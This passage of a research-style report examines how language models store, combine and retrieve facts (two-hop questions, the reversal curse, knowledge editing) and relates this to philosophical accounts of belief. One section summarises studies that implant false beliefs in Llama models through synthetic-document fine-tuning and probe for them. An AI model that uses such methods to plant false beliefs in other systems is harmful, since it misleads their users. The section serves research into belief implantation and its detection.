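Showing therefore appears in the result only to the extent that bₒᵤₜ resembles bᵢₙ. With the earlier numbers for A and B, aᵢₙ · bₒᵤₜ is 0.8 and bᵢₙ · bₒᵤₜ is −0.6. The second lookup gives 0.8 bₒᵤₜ − 0.6 cₒᵤₜ, which supports Hay again and counts against Showing. If Hay had the same vector in both roles, and that vector were at right angles to Russ's input vector, the result would be exactly cₒᵤₜ.

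Writing out the bridge avoids the problem. Once the model has written "Hay", it takes that word as input on the next pass, so it uses bᵢₙ whatever bₒᵤₜ looks like.

Balesni and colleagues propose this as the likely cause of their results, though they call it speculation. As in Wang and Sun's diagnosis of the reversal curse, nothing connects the vector for Hay as an answer to the vector for Hay as a cue, because no one-hop sentence requires the model to use the first in place of the second. The account also explains why forcing the facts into the right layers didn't help. The later layers learned Hay's birthplace from sentences that contained the word "Hay", but in the two-hop question they received the answer vector instead.

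The two accounts are compatible. A real network has different weights in each layer, so one matrix, W₁, might find Hay and a later one, W₂, might find the birthplace. This works only if W₂ stores the birthplace, and stores it under a cue that resembles W₁'s output. The layer-order account is about the first condition, and the mismatch account is about the second. Experiments on small networks have tested both.

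### A second copy of the facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 facts made of abstract symbols and many two-hop examples built from 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts, so questions that join two of them test whether the model has learned a way to combine any facts it knows.

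After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training examples but correctly answered at most 9% of new two-hop questions about the 95% of facts. Over roughly fifty times as many steps, its accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions about the other 5%, the model had not improved after two million steps.

By swapping activations between runs, Wang and colleagues found that the trained model's lower layers looked up the bridge, and its upper layers looked up the second fact in a second copy of the stored facts. The model may have eventually learned this method because it requires less storage. In one of their set-ups, remembering every two-hop example separately means storing about 274,000 answers as well as the 40,000 facts, while two copies of the facts come to at most 80,000 items. Training included weight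 decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to favour solutions that store less.

The same count explains the failure on the 5%. The upper layers store a copy of a fact only if some training example uses it as the second step. The other facts stay in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the second step of a two-hop question takes place. This adds to the layer-order account a reason why facts are stored where they are.

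A comparison task gave further support. When asked which of two entities had the larger value for some attribute, the model also succeeded on facts that had not appeared in its two-fact training examples. It could look up both values at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so it did not need a second copy of the facts.

The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts determined how quickly the model improved. With 18 examples per fact, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished learning the training set. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, each bridge appeared in only one two-hop fact, which they say may have been too few for the model to learn a general method. They add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text contains enough.

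### Loops and the form of the bridge

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of data and looked more closely at the upper layers. They found that the model answered more new questions correctly as it came to represent each bridge entity the same way regardless of which fact had led to it. To measure this, they replaced the bridge's vector at layer 5 with the same entity's vector from a different fact and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

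The upper layers had not learned to look up facts that had never served as a second step. When the model reads a single fact such as "Hay was born in Showing", its lower layers find Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn the vector for Showing into an output. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear map from the activations at layer 5 to those at the last layer. The map was almost perfect for one-hop questions and much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to do a lookup. The upper layers can therefore process sentences about Hay's birthplace without learning to find it from Hay.

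The vectors also differed, as the mismatch account predicts. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector at layer 5, where it was a result the model had computed, with its vector at layer 1 when the model read its name. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was −0.003, so the two were essentially unrelated. The model could still use familiar facts because its upper layers had learned to respond to the computed result directly.

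They then built a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice. Since the second run uses the same weights as the first, it has access to every stored fact, and training pushes the bridge into a form that those weights can use. The cosine similarity rose to 0.81. These are the looped models' scores on new two-hop questions, where a fact counts as familiar if it had appeared in two-hop training examples:

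| Model design and data | Both facts familiar | Only second familiar | Only first familiar | Neither familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Looping therefore corrects many of the ordinary model's errors on questions whose second fact is unfamiliar, but even the best design gets some questions wrong when neither fact is familiar.

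It also seems to depend on having plenty of two-hop examples. Zhang and colleagues' data had about seven per fact. Zhang and Chen used two or four, and in their tests a looped model was among the variants that failed on unfamiliar bridges. They suspected that a vector from inside the network was still the wrong kind of input for the second run, so they designed models called Baton, which turn the first run's prediction back into the vector for a word. If the first run predicts Hay, the second run receives the vector it would get from reading "Hay".

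Zhang and Chen trained these models to predict only the answers, and two of the three versions reached 96% or more on questions about unfamiliar bridges. They then removed the conversion from one of them, passing on the internal vector at the same average length as a word vector. Accuracy on unfamiliar bridges fell to 3% or less, even though the first run still identified the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time. Accuracy on familiar bridges stayed above 90%. This is the most direct evidence for the mismatch account, because the changed model found the right bridge and failed only when it had to use it. Zhang and Chen had predicted this result before running the test.

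Training on every token made the ability to join facts less stable. In the version that did best with this training, accuracy on unfamiliar bridges rose to an average peak of 78%, then fell to 49% by the end, compared with a final 99% under answer-only training. Individual runs ended between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the model still recalled every individual fact and usually found the right bridge. When Zhang and Chen inserted the correct bridge by hand, accuracy rose by at most 18 points, so most of the loss was in the second lookup.

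The extra predictions in two-hop sentences appear to cause the decline in accuracy. After "the mother of Ann's", for example, many words could follow, such as "birthplace" or "employer", and the model must spread its probability among them. Zhang and Chen replaced the actual next word in such places with an even spread over all the possible ones, and the decline remained. They then kept this change but, in two-hop sentences, trained the model only on the answer, and accuracy stayed at 99% or more. They don't know how the extra predictions damage the second lookup, and they observed the decline only in their own designs.

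### The cost of longer chains

If each hop needs its own layers and its own copy of the facts, longer chains should be much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". It learned to answer new questions of two, three and four hops without a chain of thought. In the four-hop model, the first bridge person mattered mainly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in deeper layers.

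The model needed much more training data for each added hop. It learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples, but needed 200,000 for three hops and two million for four. With one million, it still scored only 6% on four-hop questions. The amounts needed are approximate, since Yao and colleagues tried only a few training-set sizes.

The amount of training data needed grows mostly because there are more ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop combinations for each person and 160,000 four-hop combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned the four-hop task from the original 20,000 examples. Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, reduced the data needed from 100 times the original amount to five times. Mixing all the questions from the start helped much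 less.

They also prove that depth must grow with the number of hops. For a chain of k hops,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the number of hidden units and H the number of attention heads. The proof treats the question as a message. The relations come before the person's name, so a model reading left to right has to process them without knowing whom they apply to. It must then pass a description of the whole chain forward to the last few tokens, and each layer can carry only a limited number of bits.

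The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question names, and it holds only for the hardest sets of relations. The bound is also very loose in practice. For a network with 768 hidden units, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would not require a second layer until a chain had more than a million hops. The evidence that real models run out of layers after a few hops therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

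## Which consequences of a learned fact a model can reach

Balesni and colleagues knew that their models had stored both facts about Russ and Hay because they had asked about each one separately. Most wrong answers come without such a check, so the model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a form that it can't retrieve when asked that particular question. More training text would help if the fact is missing, but if it is stored, the model needs a better way to retrieve it.

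### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can store facts and still fail to answer questions about them. In one version of their experiment, the model read about each invented person 1,350 times and learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. Giving each person several differently worded biographies solved the problem.

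The theoretical paper *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions about stored facts without revisiting every fact. However, it must cover enough of the ways pretraining expressed facts. Otherwise, the model can fail to answer questions about facts it has stored.

Outsiders can't inspect the weights or training text of large commercial models, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests whether they have stored a fact by recreating the conditions of learning. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the model received the article up to the point where the answer appears, then either continued the text or answered a question that replaced the last sentence. The study counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's answers to either task were right, and as known only if the model passed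 the same threshold on four separate questions without the article, two in each direction.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Obscurity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited articles and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

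This method classifies reversal failures as failures of recall partly by definition. Its storage test always follows the order of the article, so a model that has only a forward entry passes it. The toy memory that held only bₒᵤₜ aᵢₙᵀ would count as having encoded the fact about Tom Cruise's mother, but one could equally say that it lacks the fact about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A more useful question is whether the model can get from B to A by any route.

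The likelihood tests by Berglund and colleagues found no evidence of such a route when a model answers directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) instead gave models with 8 and 70 billion parameters the first token of the answer to ordinary factual questions. This hint corrected about 60% of the failures that the models could also correct by thinking, but only 27% to 34% of the rest. When the hint and thinking both work on the same question, that is decent evidence that the model had stored the answer. But a first token also makes guessing easier. A model that doesn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is might answer correctly when given "Tom" because it has read so much about Tom Cruise.

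### Choosing from a list

A multiple-choice question is a stronger hint, because it puts the whole answer in the prompt. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The name always came first in some facts, and the description always came first in others. They then tested each fact in both directions, with and without a list of four options. Guessing from the list would be right 25% of the time. For open questions, they scored the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response.

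| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Gives name, asks for description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Gives description, asks for name | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Gives description, asks for name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Gives name, asks for description | 5–11% | 24–28% |

When the name had come before the description in training, the models could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but they usually picked it out of a list. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models can grasp that the name and the description refer to the same person, and suggest that the reversal curse is more likely a problem of recalling facts backwards.

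The facts that put the description first complicate this reading. The models could almost always name the person when asked an open question, but they did no better than chance when choosing from four names. To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact they could recall before choosing. Most of these facts began with a name, even when the question had supplied a description. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given the description and four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

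Both results make sense if the models look up each name on the list. This works for facts learned name-first. It fails for facts learned description-first, because the name doesn't help the model recall the description, and the model doesn't use the description it was given to recall the name. A model can therefore succeed on a list with facts stored only in the order it learned them, and failure doesn't show that a fact is missing.

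The models' tendency to start from names was hard to change. Training for 20 rounds instead of 3 didn't help. Lin and colleagues also trained the models on similar multiple-choice questions and answers about other celebrities. The models then did better on those celebrities but stayed near chance on the original ones. All the models they studied date from 2024 or earlier.

### The same facts in the prompt

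Lampinen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed nearly every fact about the invented celebrities when the whole training set was in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning.

Guessing would have scored 25% on the likelihood test, so a missing link between description and name does not fully explain the fine-tuned model's score near zero. The model was also strongly biased toward names that training had required it to produce, as GPT-3 may have been in the original experiment. The names in the test had always come first in their training sentences, and the model gave them low probabilities regardless of the description.

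The advantage of the prompt was smaller when made-up words replaced plausible names and descriptions. It was also small for the hardest questions in a third test, built from 110 categories of animals and objects with invented names. These questions covered everything that followed from the one fact stated about a category, such as which larger group it belongs to. Even with the documents in its prompt, the model did only slightly better on them than after fine-tuning, so putting a fact in the prompt doesn't let a model reach all of its consequences.

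In the same test, models did somewhat better than chance on reversals after fine-tuning alone, which is an exception to the reversal curse. The researchers suggest that other facts in the training set may have given the models another way to reach the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might link eagles to birds because it has also read that eagles have wings.

Researchers had a model read the training set in its prompt and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This raised the fine-tuned model's scores to about the level reached with the training set in the prompt, and sometimes above it. The original documents already implied these inferences, but training on them directly made them easier for the model to retrieve.

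### Guessing and checking

Writing out the steps usually repairs a two-hop failure because each step gives the model the cue it needs to recall the next fact. A reverse question has no such intermediate step. If a model has learned only that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", it has no fact that starts from the film and leads to her.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this contrast on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. They fine-tuned it on new facts, then on a few examples of useful reasoning written by another model, and finally rewarded it for correct answers. To check whether it had learned a general skill, they also tested it on a second set of facts that it had read but never practised reasoning about.

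The trained model did well whenever it could reach the answer by chaining facts. On syllogisms, such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It also did well on reversals when it could reach the answer another way, and these gains carried over to the second set of facts. Training on written-out inferences, the method that Lampinen and colleagues had used, brought no gain on the second set. That training appears to have stored particular consequences in the model without teaching it to derive new ones.

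Thinking helped much less on strict reversals, where the model has no other route to the answer. For the celebrity test, Chaudhry and colleagues first trained the model to produce every name at random, with no description, so that no name would be improbable merely because the model had never had to write it. Without thinking, the model still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question. With thinking, it did better, but still much worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

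In one successful example, the model had to identify the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalled and rejected more than fifteen celebrities one by one, including Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards. Each check used a fact in its trained direction, from name to description, so the reasoning did not reverse any facts.

Guessing and checking can fail because the right name never comes up or because the model accepts a wrong one. Suppose a model checks 120 names in random order, always recognizes the right one, and wrongly accepts 2% of the others. If it stops at the first name it accepts, it will be right only about 38% of the time, because it usually has to reject many wrong names first. Chaudhry and colleagues report that models are often unreliable at checking facts from memory. With a larger set of names, the model would also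 need some way to narrow down the candidates.

Real facts often give a model a way to find candidate answers. "Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?" uses the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't name the band directly could think of bands from Manchester and check where each one first played. When GPT-5 was allowed to think, its recall of the facts it had encoded rose by 19 points on reverse questions and by 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. But the model may have seen these real facts in both orders, as with those in the study's multiple-choice test. The result therefore does not show that thinking can reverse a fact learned in one order.

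Thinking also helps models recall single facts that need no reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes that the extra tokens, whatever their content, give the model more computation before it answers, and that related facts in the reasoning make the right one easier to retrieve. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), though, adding an instruction to think step by step raised recall by the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. Training models to search their memory produced larger gains.

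### When training alone carries consequences

A model can sometimes infer a fact that is not stated in any training document, without writing out any steps. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", which had the coordinates of Paris. The training data contained thousands of measurements for each place, all to cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, but did not identify the real city.

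When asked to name such a place, the model gave the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked which food people commonly eat there, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even though the other options were foods from neighbouring countries. The food question resembles a two-hop question, since the model has to connect the place to its country before it can pick a food.

A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that training moves the vector for "City 50337" close to the vector for Paris. If the two vectors overlap by 0.9, the toy memory returns everything stored about Paris, including the food, at nine tenths of full strength. Moving the vector also lowers the training loss, because it improves thousands of distance predictions at once. By contrast, learning who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is would not help a model predict any sentence about Tom Cruise's mother,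 so training does not push the model to store the reverse fact.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 seemed to reverse what it had learned. After training on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number, it could often work out the input from the output. The study gives two reasons why the reversal curse may not apply here. The functions are simple rules, not arbitrary links between new names, and the model had learned how to invert functions in pretraining. Composing two of these functions was harder, and the model beat the comparison score by only 6 points.

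For these tasks, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found for reversals. But the prompts held at most 200 examples, the researchers did not let the model reason in writing, and they had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. The models also struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly when they had to identify a mixture of two functions that had no names.

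*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to models that must use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model uses to draw new conclusions, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. In one example, the model learns to answer "crab" for Paris and is then tested on whether it also answers "crab" for Munich, which requires using stored information about the two cities.

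Feng and colleagues (2025) had studied whether models draw inferences from the facts they are trained on, and the newer study examines which facts support such inferences. The best predictor was whether a simple linear probe could read the fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning. This predicted generalization better than whether the model could recall the fact, even after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject appeared. A probe can therefore reveal differences between facts that a model recalls equally well.

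### Edited and implanted facts

Another test is to edit a fact that a model already has and check whether its consequences change too. If an edit changes the model's answer for Tom Cruise's mother, its answers about his maternal grandmother should also change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of such tests, called RippleEdits, and found that leading editing methods often failed to update related facts. A simple method that put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged did best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on the two-hop questions. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the hardest category as logical generalization, in which the edited fact must fit with the model's existing chains of reasoning.

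*MQuAKE* (2023) found the same gap between a fact and its consequences in a separate test of edited models. Nearly all the editing methods taught GPT-J a set of real changes in the world almost perfectly, but its accuracy on questions that combined these new facts with others fell well below that of the unedited model. Writing out the steps improved accuracy substantially, as it does on ordinary two-hop questions. Editing more facts at once lowered accuracy.

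A wrong answer to one of these joint questions could mean that the edit works only for one wording, that it damaged the other fact, or that the model has both facts but can't combine them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) measures each of these problems in GPT-J, and tests edits to the first fact in a chain separately from edits to the second.

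Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 24 false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, including articles and textbook passages that treated the fact as true. The others were to edit the weights directly and to write a persuasive prompt. They then gave the model tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating bakeries' spending on equipment maintenance.

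Models trained on the documents usually acted on the false fact in these tasks, as did prompted models, but models with edited weights mostly did not. However, the documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so the trained models may have read some of the consequences instead of working them out. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason for the method's success, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the method resembles repairing the reversal curse by training on reversed sentences.

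The researchers also tested how well the facts held up when challenged. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it, except when it contradicted basic science or history. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained the same way. Still, a model's response could depend on the question. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

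A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones by a model's activations mostly classified the implanted facts as true. But when Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods, the probes could identify all but the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that a difference in activations doesn't necessarily mean the model treats the fact as false, because the synthetic documents differed from ordinary text in other ways, such as using more words that express surprise.

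A more recent study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tries to combine the two methods that worked. It fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents, each preceded by a statement of the fact that the document assumed, so that the model would learn to treat facts stated in a prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model. But when someone argued against a fact from the prompt over several turns of conversation, the model gave it up more easily than models trained on documents about that one fact.

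## Explicit, implicit, tacit and dispositional belief

One of the models that Slocum and colleagues studied used a false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another. One could say that the model believed the law, did not believe it, or believed it in some weaker sense. Philosophers have distinguished several such senses for people, mostly between the 1970s and the 1990s, when many of them compared the mind to a computer. They do not all use the same terms.

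### Recorded, implied and built in

In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in what ways a computer can represent something. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains three of his categories, including explicit and implicit representation. A system represents information explicitly if it stores that information in a physical item it can interpret and use. It represents information implicitly if the information follows logically from what it represents explicitly. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

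Dennett also called something potentially explicit if the system can work it out and produce it. Whether something is implicit depends only on what follows logically from what the system stores, but whether it is potentially explicit depends on the system's machinery and how much time it has. Suppose a computer stores the product of two 500-digit prime numbers, along with the rules of arithmetic. The two primes are implicit because they follow from what it stores, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a human lifetime.

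A pocket calculator, Dennett's example of tacit representation, shows the opposite combination. It can produce the answer to 2 + 2, but it doesn't store any statement from which the answer follows. Engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules of arithmetic without looking them up. Spitzer describes a tacit representation as whatever in a system gives the system a certain disposition. If a calculator instead looked up its answers in a stored table of sums, the table's entries would be explicit representations.

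Any system that reasons must have some rules built into its wiring rather than stored. If it needed a stored rule for every step, it would also need a rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, points out that even Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view that thinking is computation on sentence-like symbols, accepted this.

An explicit belief is one whose content the system records and uses. An implicit belief is one the system does not record but that follows from what it does record. A tacit belief is one we attribute to a system because of how it is built to operate, although it has no record of the content. For example, a language model that reliably writes "an" before a vowel sound behaves as if it believed the rule for choosing between "a" and "an", whether or not it records that rule.

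In "Tacit Belief" (1986), William Lycan uses "tacit" for what this report calls implicit belief, as do several other philosophers. They would call the belief that Eeyore has ears tacit, whereas Dennett would call it implicit and use "tacit" for cases like the calculator.

Some philosophers, including Ramsey (2009) in *Tacit representation and its problems*, doubt that tacit representation is representation at all. The shape of a bridge explains why it stays up, but nobody would say it represents the laws of mechanics. Spitzer defends tacit representation using two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A representation must carry information about something, and carrying that information must be its function. A bridge fails the second condition because its function is to hold up traffic. Spitzer argues that the calculator's circuits meet both because engineers designed them to carry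 information about how to do arithmetic.

### Beliefs without end

On one common view, believing something means having a record of it in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with Kai, who gains a new belief when he reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. His memory might store this belief as a representation of that fact.

Dennett's best-known counterexample to the view that beliefs are stored records is the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Almost everyone would agree with this at once and be astonished to learn it was false, yet hardly anyone has thought about it before hearing the example. People have endlessly many beliefs like this, such as that zebras do not wear raincoats, and a finite brain cannot hold a separate record of each. Philosophers who thought that beliefs are records, including Hartry Field and Lycan, also recognized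 this difficulty.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives a version with numbers. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, fewer than a million, and so on. In case this infinite series seems like a trick, he adds a finite count. Nine features of the beer, such as its brand, price and location, with ten possible values each, give a billion closely related beliefs. If Cynthia's mind recorded even 1% of them, it would hold ten million records about the beer.

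The argument assumes that Cynthia already believes all these things. Schwitzgebel thinks she does because she would agree if asked, would be surprised to find she was wrong, and relies on them in what she does. Someone who thinks beliefs are records could reply that she has only a few of these beliefs and would form the others if the question came up.

A similar count applies to language models. At 16 bits per weight, the 405 billion weights in Llama 3.1 405B hold about 6.5 trillion bits. Storing a billion variants of each fact, at only one bit per variant, would fill that space after about 6,500 minor facts. A model that can answer an endless series of questions about zebras' clothing therefore cannot be storing each answer separately.

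Defenders of the view that beliefs are records usually say that people record a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the others. Cynthia might record that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door and derive her other beliefs about the beer from that. Schwitzgebel objects that nobody can tell which beliefs are the core ones. Cynthia might record that there is beer in the fridge, or that there is Lucky Lager in it, or both, or something else from which both follow. Measuring how quickly she answers would not show which, because response times also depend on how long she takes to process the words.

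Researchers can investigate a network more directly, since they can control its training text and edit its weights. But even if the text contains only the statement that Russ is married to Hay, researchers can't tell from this whether the network stored that statement, the statement that Russ's spouse is Hay, or something that doesn't correspond to any single English sentence.

### Levesque's two operators

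The computer scientist Levesque (1984) turned the distinction into a formal logic in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*. Earlier logics of belief followed the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who used possible worlds, complete descriptions of how things might be. In these logics, a person believes whatever is true in every world compatible with their beliefs, so everyone believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs. This is called logical omniscience. Levesque kept this account for implicit belief and added a more limited kind of belief for explicit belief.

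He wrote Lα to mean that the agent implicitly believes the sentence α, and Bα to mean that the agent explicitly believes it. To define B, he replaced possible worlds with situations. A possible world makes every basic sentence either true or false, whereas a situation can leave a sentence undecided or support it as both true and false. Bα holds if every situation that the agent allows for supports α as true. Lα holds if α is true in every possible world that fits one of those situations.

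Suppose p is "Russ is married to Hay" and q is "Russ's spouse was born in Showing". An agent who knows Hay's birthplace might explicitly believe both p and "if p then q". Suppose also that the agent allows for two situations:

- Situation 1 supports p and q as true.
- Situation 2 supports p as both true and false, and leaves q undecided.

In this logic, "if p then q" means "not p, or q". Situation 1 supports it because it supports q, and situation 2 supports it because it supports "not p". Both situations also support p, so the agent explicitly believes p and "if p then q". But the agent doesn't explicitly believe q, because situation 2 leaves q undecided. Situation 2 supports both p and "not p", so no possible world fits it. The only worlds left are those where p and q are both true, so the agent implicitly believes q.

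Implicit belief is closed under logical consequence, which means that an agent implicitly believes everything that follows from its implicit beliefs, including every logical truth. Explicit belief is not closed in this way. An agent can explicitly believe p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q. It can also fail to explicitly believe "r or not r", or explicitly believe a contradiction without explicitly believing everything else.

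Explicit belief is still closed under some simpler steps. An agent who explicitly believes "p and q" explicitly believes p and q separately, and the reverse also holds. An agent who explicitly believes p also explicitly believes "p or r" for any r. For example, anyone who explicitly believes that Russ is married to Hay also explicitly believes that either Russ is married to Hay or zebras wear overcoats. An agent with any explicit beliefs therefore has infinitely many of them too, so Levesque's B does not describe a list of records.

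The logic also does not represent the direction in which an agent learned something. An agent explicitly believes "p and q" exactly when it explicitly believes "q and p". A fact and its reverse, such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", are two unconnected basic sentences unless someone adds a rule to connect them. The logic can describe an agent that does not draw a conclusion, but not one whose ability to recall a fact depends on which name it starts from.

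In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. They also proposed a logic of awareness, in which people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. A now standard approach treats explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. Giordani criticizes this approach in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* and tries to replace it.

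The two-hop experiments give a reason to doubt the standard approach. Balesni and colleagues' models could use the names Russ, Hay and Showing, and could answer questions about each fact separately. If awareness only means having the relevant concepts, the models were aware of everything in the conclusion but still could not produce it without writing out an intermediate step.

### Beliefs at rest

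Someone who knows that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal still believes it while asleep. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is active in thought and dispositional when a person holds it without thinking of it. The distinction between explicit and implicit belief concerns whether the mind has a record of the belief. A belief can be both explicit and dispositional, since the mind may have a record that Lisbon is the capital without using it.

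According to Steiner, Fodor required explicit representation only when a belief helps cause someone's thinking or behaviour. His motto, "No intentional causation without explicit representation", therefore allows people to have dispositional beliefs without explicitly representing their content. When someone hears the question about zebras and overcoats, the belief becomes occurrent, and Fodor would expect the mind to contain a representation of it at that moment.

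In a 1994 paper, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe, which are weaker but easy to confuse with them. A person's belief about their mother's first name is a dispositional belief, because they already have it and only need to recall it. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person doesn't yet have.

Schwitzgebel uses the number 112 to illustrate a disposition to believe. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and the digits of 112 add up to 4. Someone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but they probably don't believe it until they have thought about it.

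A correct answer cannot show whether a person already believed something or was only disposed to believe it, because someone who recalls the answer and someone who works it out may say the same thing. Speed is not a reliable guide either, since people can take longer to recall a name than to add three digits. The difference may show only in what people expect when nobody has asked them the question. Suppose a host with tables for three is expecting 112 guests. If she already believes that 112 is not divisible by 3, she may expect someone to be left over after filling 37 tables. If she is only disposed to believe it, the last guest may surprise her, although she could have worked it out in a few seconds.

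The line between the two isn't sharp, as Schwitzgebel accepts. The belief about zebras could fall on either side, because people don't seem to work anything out before they agree, but they don't seem to remember anything about zebras and overcoats either.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something consists of having dispositions, whether or not the mind keeps a record. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) describes a disposition with a conditional statement that if a certain condition holds, the object will, or probably will, enter a certain state. For example, salt is soluble in water because it tends to dissolve when put there. Putting it in water is the trigger, and dissolving is the manifestation.

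A belief involves many dispositions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whom Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, therefore called beliefs "multi-track". In Ryle's example, people who believe the ice is dangerously thin tell others so, and they also skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters.

Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its stereotype. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so when asked, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprise if there is none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. These dispositions concern behaviour, conscious experience and further thoughts. On his account, a person believes that there is beer in the fridge if they fit the stereotype well enough in the respects that matter in the context, and no single disposition is necessary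 or sufficient.

Failing to show a disposition doesn't always count against having the belief. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a guest because he doesn't want to share. Schwitzgebel calls such failures excused, and suggests that they are usually confined to particular circumstances. Once the guest has left, Joe behaves like anyone else with that belief.

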